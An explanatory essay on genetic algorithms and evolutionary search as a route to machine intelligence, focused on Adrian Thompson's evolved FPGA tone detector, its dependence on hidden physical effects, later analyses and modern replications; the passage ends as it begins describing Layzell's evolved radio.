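# Evolutionary search and genetic algorithms as a route to machine intelligence, and why their products are hard to understand and combine

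## How evolutionary search works and why it was thought to lead to machine intelligence

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by repeatedly varying candidates, scoring them and keeping the better ones. Engineers have used such algorithms to design circuits, antennas, neural networks and computer programs. The best-known kind is the genetic algorithm, which encodes each candidate as a string of symbols and usually makes new candidates by combining parts of two existing ones.

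Evolutionary search attracted people who wanted to build intelligent machines because natural evolution also works by variation and selection, and it produced human beings without anyone directing it. But because nobody designs the products of a search, nobody may be able to explain why a high-scoring one works or predict what will happen when it becomes part of a larger system.

### A genetic algorithm worked through by hand

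Genetic algorithms take their vocabulary from biology. The genotype is the encoded description of a candidate, usually a string of bits. The phenotype is the working thing that the algorithm builds from that description and tests. The population is the set of current candidates, and the fitness function is the rule for scoring them. The algorithm uses these scores to select candidates, and one round of scoring, selection and breeding makes a generation. According to the survey article *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?*, the phenotype also faces the struggle for survival in nature, while the genotype keeps the benefit.

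Suppose an engineer wants a majority-vote circuit, which has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when at least two of them are 1. Three inputs make eight combinations, so a string of eight bits can describe any circuit with three inputs and one output. The first bit gives the output for 000, the second for 001, and so on up to 111. The string is the genotype, and the circuit configured from it is the phenotype. The fitness function feeds the circuit all eight combinations and counts the right answers. The engineer starts from four random strings, A to D.

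| Generation | String | Origin | Right answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: 01010110 | random | 6 |
| First | B: 10000011 | random | 5 |
| First | C: 00111001 | random | 4 |
| First | D: 11100100 | random | 2 |
| Second | A: 01010110 | copied unchanged | 6 |
| Second | E: 01010111 | first six bits of A, last two of B | 7 |
| Second | F: 10100010 | first six bits of B, last two of A, third bit flipped | 3 |
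| Second | G: 01011101 | first four bits of A, last four of C, sixth bit flipped | 5 |

The algorithm first selects parents at random, weighted by score, so A, with 6 of the population's 17 points, has a 35% chance in each draw and D has 12%. Suppose it pairs A with B and A with C. Crossover then cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the pieces. Cutting A and B after the sixth bit yields E, with seven right answers, and F, with four. Cutting A and C after the fourth bit yields G, which also scores four. Mutation then flips a few bits at random, and in this case F loses a point and G gains one. Elitism passes the best candidate, A, to the next generation unchanged. D leaves no descendants. The average score has risen from 4.25 to 5.25 and the best from 6 to 7.

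String E is now wrong on only one combination, 001. The algorithm doesn't record which one, because the fitness function returned only the number 7. A mutation that flips one bit of E has one chance in eight of correcting the error. The other seven possible flips would make the circuit worse, and selection would probably discard the result.

An engineer could try all 256 eight-bit strings, but real genotypes are far longer. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the British researcher Adrian Thompson evolved a tone detector from strings of 1,800 bits, of which there are about 10^542. Thompson used much the same procedure as above, keeping a population of 50, copying the fittest string unchanged, and breeding the other 49 from selected parents, with a 70% chance of crossover and an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Selection was by rank, so the fittest string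 had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one, regardless of how much fitter it was.

Researchers have disagreed about which of these operations contributes most to the search. John Holland, the American computer scientist who invented the method, gave crossover the main role in his 1992 article *Genetic Algorithms*. Each eight-bit string is a sample of the 256 patterns it matches, such as "all strings that begin with 11", so a few thousand strings test a vastly larger number of patterns. Strings with good patterns leave more offspring, and crossover tries those patterns in new combinations. Compact patterns, which Holland called building blocks, survive best because a random cut seldom falls inside them. In a six-bit string, a cut separates the first two positions one time in five, and the first from the last every time. Holland saw mutation, at about one flip in 10,000 symbols,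 mainly as insurance against a population in which every string had become alike.

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, gave mutation a much larger role. In hardware design the number of components is often open, and the authors argued that a search of this kind has to work with a population whose members already resemble one another. Crossover then swaps nearly identical pieces, and most of the novelty has to come from mutation. How much mutation a population can bear follows from a formula that Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster derived for evolving molecules:

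m = ln(σ) / l

Here m is the highest mutation rate per bit at which the population can keep its best string, l is the length of the string, and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the rest. For σ between 2 and 20, the limit is between about 0.7 and 3 mutations per string, whatever the string's length. Above this limit, mutation spreads the population out faster than selection can concentrate it around the best string, and the search becomes random.

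### What the search needs

An evolutionary algorithm needs a score for every candidate and a path of small improvements from poor designs to good ones. The path is harder to supply. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored circuits only on whether their output voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, because a circuit that had moved slightly in the right direction scored no better than one that had not. He succeeded when he used a finer measurement, the average voltage.

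The path to a better design may include neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged. For example, if a two-bit genotype scores 1 only when both bits are 1, mutating 00 to 01 doesn't raise the score, but it puts 11 one mutation away. Thompson and colleagues argued that neutral mutations let a population drift a long way across the space of designs, so it gets stuck on mediocre ones less often than the comparison to a hill climber suggests.

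An evolutionary algorithm only compares scores, so it does not need a gradient, which is the calculated direction in which to move each adjustable number to improve the result. Most neural network training depends on gradients, which exist only where small changes have smooth effects. Evolutionary search does not have this restriction, so it can work on wiring, program code or anything else that a string can describe.

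Evolutionary search also doesn't need a theory of the solution. Holland considered this its great attraction, because nobody has to specify in advance all the features of a problem and the actions a program should take. Opacity was part of the method's early appeal, since Holland thought researchers might breed programs that solve problems "even when no person can fully understand their structure".

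Two variants, genetic programming and neuroevolution, recur in later work. Genetic programming evolves programs, or instructions for building something. Koza described it in *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms* as Holland's algorithm applied to a population of computer programs. It needs a suitable encoding, because a random change to the text of an ordinary program usually breaks it. Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to set the weights or structure of neural networks. An early system, *The Genesys System*, evolved simulated ants to follow a crooked and broken trail, using either small neural networks or simpler automata to control them. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population followed the trail almost perfectly.

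### From Turing to Holland

The idea of evolutionary search is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that intellectual activity consists mainly of kinds of search. One of them was "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes and judges combinations by their survival value.

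Two years later, Turing (1950) turned the idea into a proposal. He thought programming an adult mind by hand might take sixty people fifty years, so he suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would test how well it learned, then try another. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

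Turing hoped that the search for a good child program would go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a mutation to fix it. He also wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. These claims are compatible as long as the child program is simple and the complexity comes from its education. But if the search produces a complicated child program, the experimenter can no longer trace the causes of its weaknesses, and the search loses some of the speed advantage Turing hoped for.

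R. M. Friedberg, a medical student who spent a summer at IBM, tested a related idea. The Harvard Crimson reported the reasoning in January 1958 that people must either reduce activities such as translation to an exact science or build a machine that can manage without precise instructions. Friedberg's learning procedure tried many programs and, for each location in the program, favoured the instruction most often associated with success. Each program had 64 instructions, and a typical task was to compute the logical AND of two bits.

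On very simple problems, the learner took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. This was because an instruction helps or harms only in combination with others, so a separate record for each instruction gives little information about which groups of them work. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reported that the first success on one of the simplest tasks came after several hundred thousand errors, and calculated that a task combining two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long.

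If one random program in 300,000 solves each task, only one in 90 billion solves both, whereas a search that can tackle the tasks separately needs about 600,000 trials. In their second report, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) found some benefit in grading individual instructions, but the clearest gains came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in turn.

Fogel, Owens and Walsh, working in San Diego, evolved finite-state machines in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965). A finite-state machine has a fixed set of internal states, and its current state determines how it responds to the next input symbol and which state it enters afterwards. They treated intelligence as the ability to predict one's surroundings and to turn the prediction into a suitable response. They randomly mutated a parent machine to produce an offspring,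 ran both on the history observed so far, and kept the one with the higher score as the next parent. Their method did not use mating, and it scored whole machines, whereas Friedberg had scored single instructions.

Holland thought mutation alone was too weak, and by the mid-1960s he had worked out the genetic algorithm, which centres on crossover. Over the next decade he extended it to classifier systems, sets of condition-and-action rules written as bit strings that can represent any computer program. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gave the field its theory. Koza later judged that Holland was right to promise applications to artificial intelligence in the subtitle. Few computer scientists took notice of his work before the late 1980s.

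### The argument from natural evolution

The case for evolution as a route to machine intelligence has a simple form:

1. Natural evolution produced minds.
2. It did so by inherited variation and selection, with no designer who understood the result.
3. A computer can carry out variation and selection on encoded designs.
4. Nothing else that natural evolution depended on is out of reach of the artificial version.
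5. Therefore artificial evolution can produce minds, and nobody need understand how they work.

Thompson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to complex systems in general and called natural evolution "the existence proof for the viability of this approach", "given appropriate resources". That condition is part of the fourth premise, on which the argument depends most. According to *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?*, life began about four billion years ago and changed slowly for some 3.5 billion of those years. Most of the lines that evolution explored died out. How much computation it would take to repeat the process is a separate question.

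Another objection would remain even with more computing power. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* argues that engineers lack the conditions that let adaptation succeed in the wild. Natural evolution had no specification to meet, and any organism that survived counted as a success, whereas an engineer wants one particular thing. On this view, natural evolution shows that blind search finds remarkable designs, but it is much weaker evidence that blind search will find a specified one. The objection is weaker for a broad goal, which "some kind of intelligence" may be, than for a specific one, such as a circuit that must add two numbers.

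Even if all four premises hold and evolutionary search produces a working mind, people may not be able to understand how it works. Neuroscientists are still trying to explain the minds that natural evolution produced.

### How engineers keep designs understandable

Conventional design relies on simplification because nobody can think about everything in a machine at once. To design a circuit on paper without simplifying, an engineer would have to simultaneously solve equations for the electrical and electromagnetic behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Thompson described three steps that designers take to avoid this. They break the system into smaller parts that they can understand individually. They restrict the interactions between those parts so that they can understand the interactions too. Then they repeat both steps at higher levels, treating each group of finished parts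 as a single part.

A module is a part that affects the rest of the system mainly through a declared interface, which is the stated set of inputs, outputs and conditions through which it is meant to interact with other parts. An engineer who knows the interface of the majority circuit can wire it into a larger machine and ignore what is inside. Modules make a functional decomposition possible, meaning an explanation of the whole that assigns a role to each part, such as adding numbers or storing the sum.

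Digital designers treat a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, although a real one passes through intermediate states whenever it changes. To keep those states from affecting the result, they usually add a clock, a regular signal that makes each part wait until the others have settled. Thompson and colleagues pointed out that every such simplification rules out circuits that would have worked well. Designers accept this loss so that their model of the circuit stays accurate.

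Selection based only on a score does not reward a tidy design. Two circuits that answer all eight input combinations correctly both score 8, even if one has a simple diagram and in the other every component affects every other. If a mutation creates a stray interaction between two distant components and raises the score, selection keeps it. Holland's building blocks do not change this, because a building block is a pattern of symbols that tends to accompany high scores and has no declared inputs and outputs. It may also help only when particular symbols appear elsewhere on the string.

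Evolution can produce modules, such as the cells, tissues and organs of living things. The biologist Günter Wagner has argued that evolution needs a kind of modularity, so that a mutation can improve one feature without upsetting the rest. Thompson and colleagues took this argument seriously, but expected that any modules that helped evolution might look radically different from an engineer's.

Some evolved products are also easy to understand because of how a person encoded them. Holland described an experiment by Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Before the search began, the researchers defined each of the 64 bits in a genotype as the reply to one possible history of the last three rounds, so they could say what the winning strategy did. Evolution found tit for tat, which copies the opponent's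 last move, and then improved on it by exploiting opponents who kept cooperating when cheated.

### Working, explaining and combining

Three questions about an evolved design are easy to confuse: whether it works, whether anyone can explain it, and whether an engineer can use it as part of something larger.

A fitness function scores a design only under the conditions that the tests sampled. These may not cover what engineers call the design's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it must work. A circuit may therefore pass every test in the laboratory and fail in a hotter room.

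For an engineer, an explanation of a design lets someone predict what it will do when a component fails or the task changes. A complete wiring diagram may fall well short of that, because it shows the connections but not what they are for.

Engineers can sometimes use a part without understanding how it works. They could build an evolved majority circuit into a larger machine, for example, provided that it passes all eight tests and that nothing except its three inputs affects its output. Both conditions quickly become harder to meet as circuits grow. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs and about 18 quintillion input combinations, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second. For such a circuit, engineers need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification for every permitted input.

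The condition about outside influences can fail even when a circuit passes every test, because the circuit may depend on the temperature of the room or a quirk of one particular chip, which no interface lists as an input. Someone who works out exactly how such a circuit functions may find that it won't work anywhere else.

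## Thompson's evolved tone detector

The best-known circuit with hidden dependencies of this kind is a detector that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose memory contents determine its circuit, and tested every candidate on the chip itself. Researchers call this intrinsic evolution, while extrinsic evolution tests candidates in simulation. Thompson was the first to evolve an FPGA configuration intrinsically.

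The Sussex group practised unconstrained evolution, which searches for designs without engineers' usual rules, such as using a clock or separate modules. Thompson and colleagues had already used it to evolve a controller that kept a robot away from walls. The controller turned sonar echoes directly into motor pulses using 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops, which are one-bit storage elements. It kept working when a fault froze any one bit of memory. On the FPGA, Thompson let the search change the wiring too.

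### A hundred cells and no clock

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours and computes a simple logical function of two or three of them. In each direction it sends out either the result or one of the signals it received. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so the genotype has 1,800 bits. Every connection inside the chip runs one way, so two outputs can never be connected to each other and no string of bits can damage the hardware.

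Thompson didn't let the circuit use a clock, or a resistor and capacitor outside the chip. Either would have made the task trivial, because the circuit could have timed the input against it. A signal gets through a cell in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. The search had to arrange a hundred of these fast cells so that together they responded to the much slower tone, and many people thought it couldn't be done.

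For each test, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded a string and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, measured the circuit's output during each tone. The computer then calculated the score:

fitness = (1/5) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 scale the readings so that a circuit copying its input to its output gets 1 for each frequency and a score of 1 − 1 = 0. The tones were square waves, which are high half the time, so a steady 5 volts gives a reading about twice that of a copied tone. A perfect detector, which outputs 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other, therefore scores about 2. Either tone can drive the output high because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference.

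The two constants differ by less than 1%, but the search depended on that difference. The integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so with equal constants a plain connection from input to output would have earned a small score. Thompson found that the population could not evolve beyond that solution.

The integrator could detect when the output sagged slightly more during one tone than during the other, which Thompson's earlier attempts could not do because they scored only logic levels.

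The run lasted 5,000 generations with a population of 50, which makes about 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, the tests took about two weeks of the two to three weeks that the experiment lasted, during which Thompson worked on something else. There are 2^1800 possible configurations. A single cell has 2^18, or 262,144, possible settings, which is slightly more than the number of tests in the whole run.

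This comparison doesn't measure how hard the problem was, because many strings may produce working detectors and nobody has counted them. Thompson deliberately left open as many kinds of solution as he could. But none of the 50 random strings at the start showed any ability to do the task, so the search had to use scores to find a working detector.

### How the behaviour changed

Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output throughout the run and photographed what the best circuit of the day was doing.

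| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| First | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high half | The same |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Still largely a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady 5 V | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with odd waveforms | Mostly low, with odd waveforms |
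| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 5,000 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

By generation 1,100 the circuit had a tidy response to one tone but had made little progress with the other. Under the formula, outputting a steady 5 volts for one tone and copying the input for the other scores about 1, half the maximum. Over the next 300 generations the population's output became ragged. The score depends only on average voltages, so a messy waveform scores higher than a clean one whenever it separates the averages further. Later the output switched to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, which did not lower the score because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference between the averages.

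Thompson wrote that the waveforms around generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The evolving circuits had no clock or other design rules to keep their gates at 0 or 1, so the gates also spent time at values in between. The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip could switch between logic levels.

The photographs from generation 3,500 show the desired behaviour, although rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100, after which nothing visible changed. By the time the scores began to rise, the strings in the population were already very similar to one another, as the Sussex group had expected from its theory of converged populations.

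### Cells that were not wired to the output

To find out which parts of the final circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every route a signal could take to the output. He removed the cells and wires that were not on any of these routes, which left about half of the circuit.

He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it kept the clamp and tried another. This procedure failed for some cells in the top left corner, because clamping any one of them did too little harm for the tests to detect, while clamping them all did noticeable harm. Thompson checked those cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

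Thompson was left with 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit worse. He had already removed several of them from the diagram because no wired path led from them to the output. Clamping one of these, in the top left corner, caused occasional unwanted pulses in the output or made it change slightly late. Another, at the bottom right, had two active signals passing through it, but its computed output was not connected to anything. Clamping that output severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

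The core may be small because this protects it from mutations, rather than because it saves cells. In genetic algorithms like this one, populations tend to drift towards designs that mutations seldom harm, and a circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer bits that a mutation can spoil.

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, though he added that a genius might prove him wrong. The comparison holds only under his conditions, which excluded the clock an engineer would normally have.

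### Temperature and position

During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case was within about five degrees of 31°C. At that temperature, the output was steady at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, so both test tones were well within the ranges where the output was steady. Between those frequencies, the output pulsed, and it spent more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose.

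To test other temperatures, Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip and, on a cool evening, opened all the laboratory windows. The dividing line between high and low tones moved. At 43°C the output began to drop briefly to 0 during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5°C it began to jump briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit could time the tones only by the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more. Ordinary digital circuits usually behave identically over a wide range of temperatures and fail abruptly outside it.

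Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The string that had been the best lost about 7% of its score, which for a nearly perfect detector means that the average difference between its two outputs shrank from 5 volts to about 4.65. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. When he moved the population back to the old region, the most recent best string got worse, and another member again worked perfectly.

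One could therefore accept that an evolved circuit fits only one chip, and retune it for each new one. In this experiment, 100 generations take about seven hours of testing, which is a long time for a simple part, but a task with quicker tests would take less time. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) cites similar, industry-minded work by Eiichi Takahashi's group, which used genetic algorithms to correct the clock timing of finished chips one at a time.

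### What the 1999 analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis of the circuit in 1999. They allowed that it might have no functional decomposition, so they did not insist on finding a role for every part. They asked narrower questions that would matter to someone who wanted to use the circuit, above all whether it would keep working. A five-second fitness test can't settle that, because heat, noise and ageing change components over time. Even if the components are perfectly stable, a circuit's own dynamics can make it behave quite differently after a long period of normal operation.

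They thought that the analyst's job at times resembled neuroscience more than electronics, and they listed eight tactics for it:

- Probe the internal signals, and put the circuit under abnormal conditions, such as strange inputs, other temperatures or replaced parts.
- Apply mathematics to whichever parts are simple enough.
- Simulate the circuit, if only to learn how much it depends on details that the simulation leaves out.
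- Rebuild it from separate components, whose signals are easy to reach.
- Measure its power consumption, which reveals when internal voltages are changing.
- Listen for its electromagnetic emissions with a radio receiver.
- Study its ancestors, in which a mechanism may be plainer than it is after long refinement.
- Compare it with slightly different members of the same population.

They first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drew the circuit as a logic diagram, which they divided into three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops, through which a gate's output can travel back to its own input. A high input to the circuit breaks all of these loops. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of its other input, and that constant output can fix the output of the next gate. Within 20 nanoseconds of the circuit's input going high, A and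 B settle into fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low again. Part C is a loop with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. It normally holds a constant value and provides the circuit's output.

Thompson and Layzell noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. They then found that the circuit responded correctly to a single pulse, although no fitness test had required it to. The circuit distinguishes the two tones by the length of their high pulses, which last 50 microseconds in a 10 kHz square wave and 500 microseconds in a 1 kHz wave. Within 200 nanoseconds of a pulse's end, the output goes high if the pulse was short and low if it was long. The length of the low intervals makes no difference, as long as each lasts at least 200 nanoseconds.

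This was very hard to believe, because the whole circuit appeared to be at rest during the pulse. Parts A and B stopped within 20 nanoseconds and C was static, yet what happened afterwards depended on how long they had been at rest. The most obvious explanation was that some activity continued undetected inside the circuit.

Thompson and Layzell looked for activity inside the circuit during the pulse in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level. They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time, which sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the detector was working, and saw no activity. They also designed a two-cell trap to catch any circulating glitches too brief to show at the pin, and it caught none. Neither a simulation with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances nor a copy built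 from separate chips reproduced the successful behaviour.

Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the circuit's ancestry when they went back to the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. That circuit's immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

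Part A of the final circuit still behaves much like that ancestor. When the input goes low, A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C convert this difference into a steady output. C then holds that output while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating. Thompson and Layzell could simulate what B and C do.

The conversion depends on exactly how long signals take to travel from A to B and C. The cells with no wired path to the output all lie beside the routes of these signals or form part of them. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping those cells on the chip, so the cells fine-tune the delays.

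Thompson and Layzell could not explain how A's starting state comes to depend on the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, self-heating and metastability, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm it. This would fit the failure of the simulation and of the rebuilt circuit, since neither would have contained that capacitance.

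By 1999, only one physical effect in the circuit remained unexplained, but popular accounts often stop at the 1997 mystery and say that Thompson never found out how the circuit worked. When he clamped the cells that these accounts describe as unconnected, one had a severe effect, but those in the top left corner caused only small faults. The accounts say that the circuit died without these cells. The design performed worse on another chip of the same model, which popular accounts turn into failure on every other chip. The often-quoted 7% refers to a move within one chip.

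The analysis also came close to a functional decomposition, in which A is the source of the difference and C stores the answer. But A, B and C are not modules in an engineer's sense, because the interface between them includes timings that the logic diagram doesn't specify. Replacing B with a logically equivalent block would change the delays and probably break the detector.

### Could an engineer rely on it?

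*Circuit Shorts*, a 2021 column in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, concluded that a circuit no human can fully understand is hard or even impossible to verify fully. This seems right, but Thompson and Layzell showed that an engineer can get a useful guarantee with much less understanding. A high input forces the circuit's logic into the same fixed state on every cycle, a thousand times a second at 1 kHz, so a slow build-up towards some new mode of behaviour is highly unlikely. They could conclude this without knowing how A registers the length of a pulse.

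The guarantee covers only the circuit's own dynamics. Heat still shifts the frequency boundary between the tones, and nobody can predict how the timing will change as the chip ages without knowing the physical effect that produces it.

For critical uses, Thompson and Layzell proposed placing complex circuits inside a simpler framework that detects failures and recovers from them, for example by resetting the faulty circuit to a safe state. The framework could be simple enough for formal verification even when the circuit inside it is not. The more engineers know about how a circuit fails, the easier such a framework is to build.

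The tone detector would be an awkward candidate for this framework, which suits circuits whose errors are easier to recognise than to avoid and whose failures come from a bad internal state. A monitor could catch the flicker of an overheated detector, since a correct output stays constant for as long as the tone lasts. But to catch a steady wrong answer, the monitor would have to tell the tones apart itself, which would make the evolved circuit unnecessary. Resetting an overheated detector would not fix it, because the input already resets the logic on every cycle.

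### Evolving circuits on several chips at once

Critics usually object that Thompson's approach produces fragile circuits. He replied in 1997 that the circuit had adapted to the conditions it met, so the way to get a robust one was to vary those conditions. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, each held at a different temperature and run at a range of supply voltages. Each candidate's score would depend on its performance on all the chips. The chips would run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer than before.

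Thompson expected evolution to find general solutions more easily than specialised ones, but he did not consider success certain, since no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. Still, the enlarged test removes the reward for relying on one chip's peculiarities, because a circuit that does so will score badly on the other nine.

Thompson took up this plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). Whitley and colleagues describe his apparatus, which he called the Evolvatron, as an artificial environment that exposed candidate circuits to a set of controlled pressures while they evolved. They conclude from his paper that the conditions during evolution are critical to whether the finished circuit keeps working.

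Thompson and Layzell returned to the original task in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). In their student slides, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, Silva and Floriano summarise the aim as a circuit that separates 1 kHz from 10 kHz but must now also be robust.

A later experiment with different hardware gives clearer evidence about moving a circuit to another part of a chip. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits on a chip with a 16 by 16 grid of configurable transistors. Some circuits steered a small wheeled robot towards a visual target, using a deliberately poor camera, and others recognised spoken commands. During evolution the real chip controlled a simulated robot, and the finished controllers then worked on the physical one. In some experiments the circuits had to work in several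 areas of the chip, and evolution produced controllers that did. This shows that a search can overcome variation across a chip when the fitness function includes it. However, areas of one chip have much the same temperature and power supply, so the experiment only partly answers the objection.

### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

Soon after Thompson's experiments, Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family, which included his chip. The company had published what every configuration bit did. Other manufacturers kept this information secret, partly for security, and without it researchers could not evolve the bits directly. Reviewers of the field have attributed the end of this research to long tests and the difficulty of scaling up. Whitley and colleagues blame the loss of the chip and say nothing showed that the approach was a dead end. Evolved digital hardware, which had to be exactly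 right and did not depend on this chip, had its own scaling problems.

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, had by then provided independent evidence of fragility in FPGA circuits evolved to oscillate at chosen frequencies. The circuits came close to their targets, but their frequencies varied with the temperature and the individual piece of silicon.

The raw bits became accessible again in 2015, when hobbyists presented a reverse-engineered description of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA. Whitley and colleagues used 96 of its logic blocks in a 6-by-16 strip, again without a clock. These blocks, at 864 bits each, are far more complicated than the old cells, so they let the search vary only the connections to neighbouring blocks and one logical function per block.

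They first evolved circuits whose output voltage swung as widely as possible, to check that the method worked. Then they repeated one of Thompson's earlier experiments, in which he evolved an oscillator with a period of about a millisecond. The score was 1 divided by the difference, in hertz, between the target and measured frequencies, so a circuit scored 0.01 if it was 100 Hz off, 0.25 if it was 4 Hz off, and 1 if it was 1 Hz off.

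The best score was a quarter of the maximum after 70 generations and reached the maximum five generations later. But when the researchers measured the winner repeatedly, its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. They suspected, among other things, that the one-second test was too short and the score too steep. A steep score can let an unsteady oscillator win on one lucky measurement.

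Moving the circuit to other chips impaired it more than in Thompson's case. Whitley and colleagues loaded the best oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, though it recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

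For comparison, they had designed an unclocked oscillator by hand, a simple chain of blocks that pass a signal along. On four chips it ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. So the chips themselves differ by only a few per cent. These differences slightly changed the frequency of the hand-made circuit, but they could make the evolved one fail completely.

Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone detector when they published. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, evolved one on a modern chip, the iCE40, by mapping Thompson's cells onto it. The result shows that the task did not depend on an oddity of the XC6216's design. Their system could also reconfigure the chip over 130 times as fast as earlier systems, partly because it loaded each circuit without first writing it to permanent memory.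 A similar speed-up would cut Whitley and colleagues' time per circuit from about 3.5 seconds to less than 30 milliseconds. It would help less with tone detection, because playing the tones took up almost all of Thompson's five seconds per test.

*BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source toolchain for the same chip, lets anyone run such experiments with an inexpensive board. Its built-in fitness functions reward a target pulse rate, voltage variation, or both, but not tone detection.

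Whitley (2024), in *Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks*, used evolution on FPGAs in a more conventional way. He designed a digital circuit that imitates a neural network of up to 628 neurons, whose states change continuously over time, and used evolution to set the network's parameters. The chip calculates the neurons' behaviour with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and tests candidates much faster than a processor could. The stray physical effects that Thompson's detector relied on play no part, because evolution doesn't design the circuit.

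## Evolved oscillators that worked as radio receivers

Thompson's detector relied on physical effects inside its chip. Some circuits that his colleague Layzell later evolved also relied on equipment elsewhere in the room. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave. Half of his runs produced one, but some high-scoring circuits were picking up radio waves from nearby computers. Jon Bird and Layzell described both results in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

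### An oscillator without capacitors

Layzell ran the experiment on his evolvable motherboard, a triangular grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches. Components sit on small plug-in boards, and a computer can connect any pin to any other in less than a millisecond by closing the right switches. Layzell designed the motherboard mainly so that test equipment could reach every point of a circuit, which an FPGA does not allow (Layzell 1998, *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*). But the switches are semiconductor devices in sealed chips, and each has a little resistance, capacitance and inductance, which can affect how the circuit works.

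Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to make on a chip and expensive to add outside it. Layzell therefore gave the search ten bipolar transistors (a common type of amplifying component) but no capacitors, and set a target frequency of 25 kHz.

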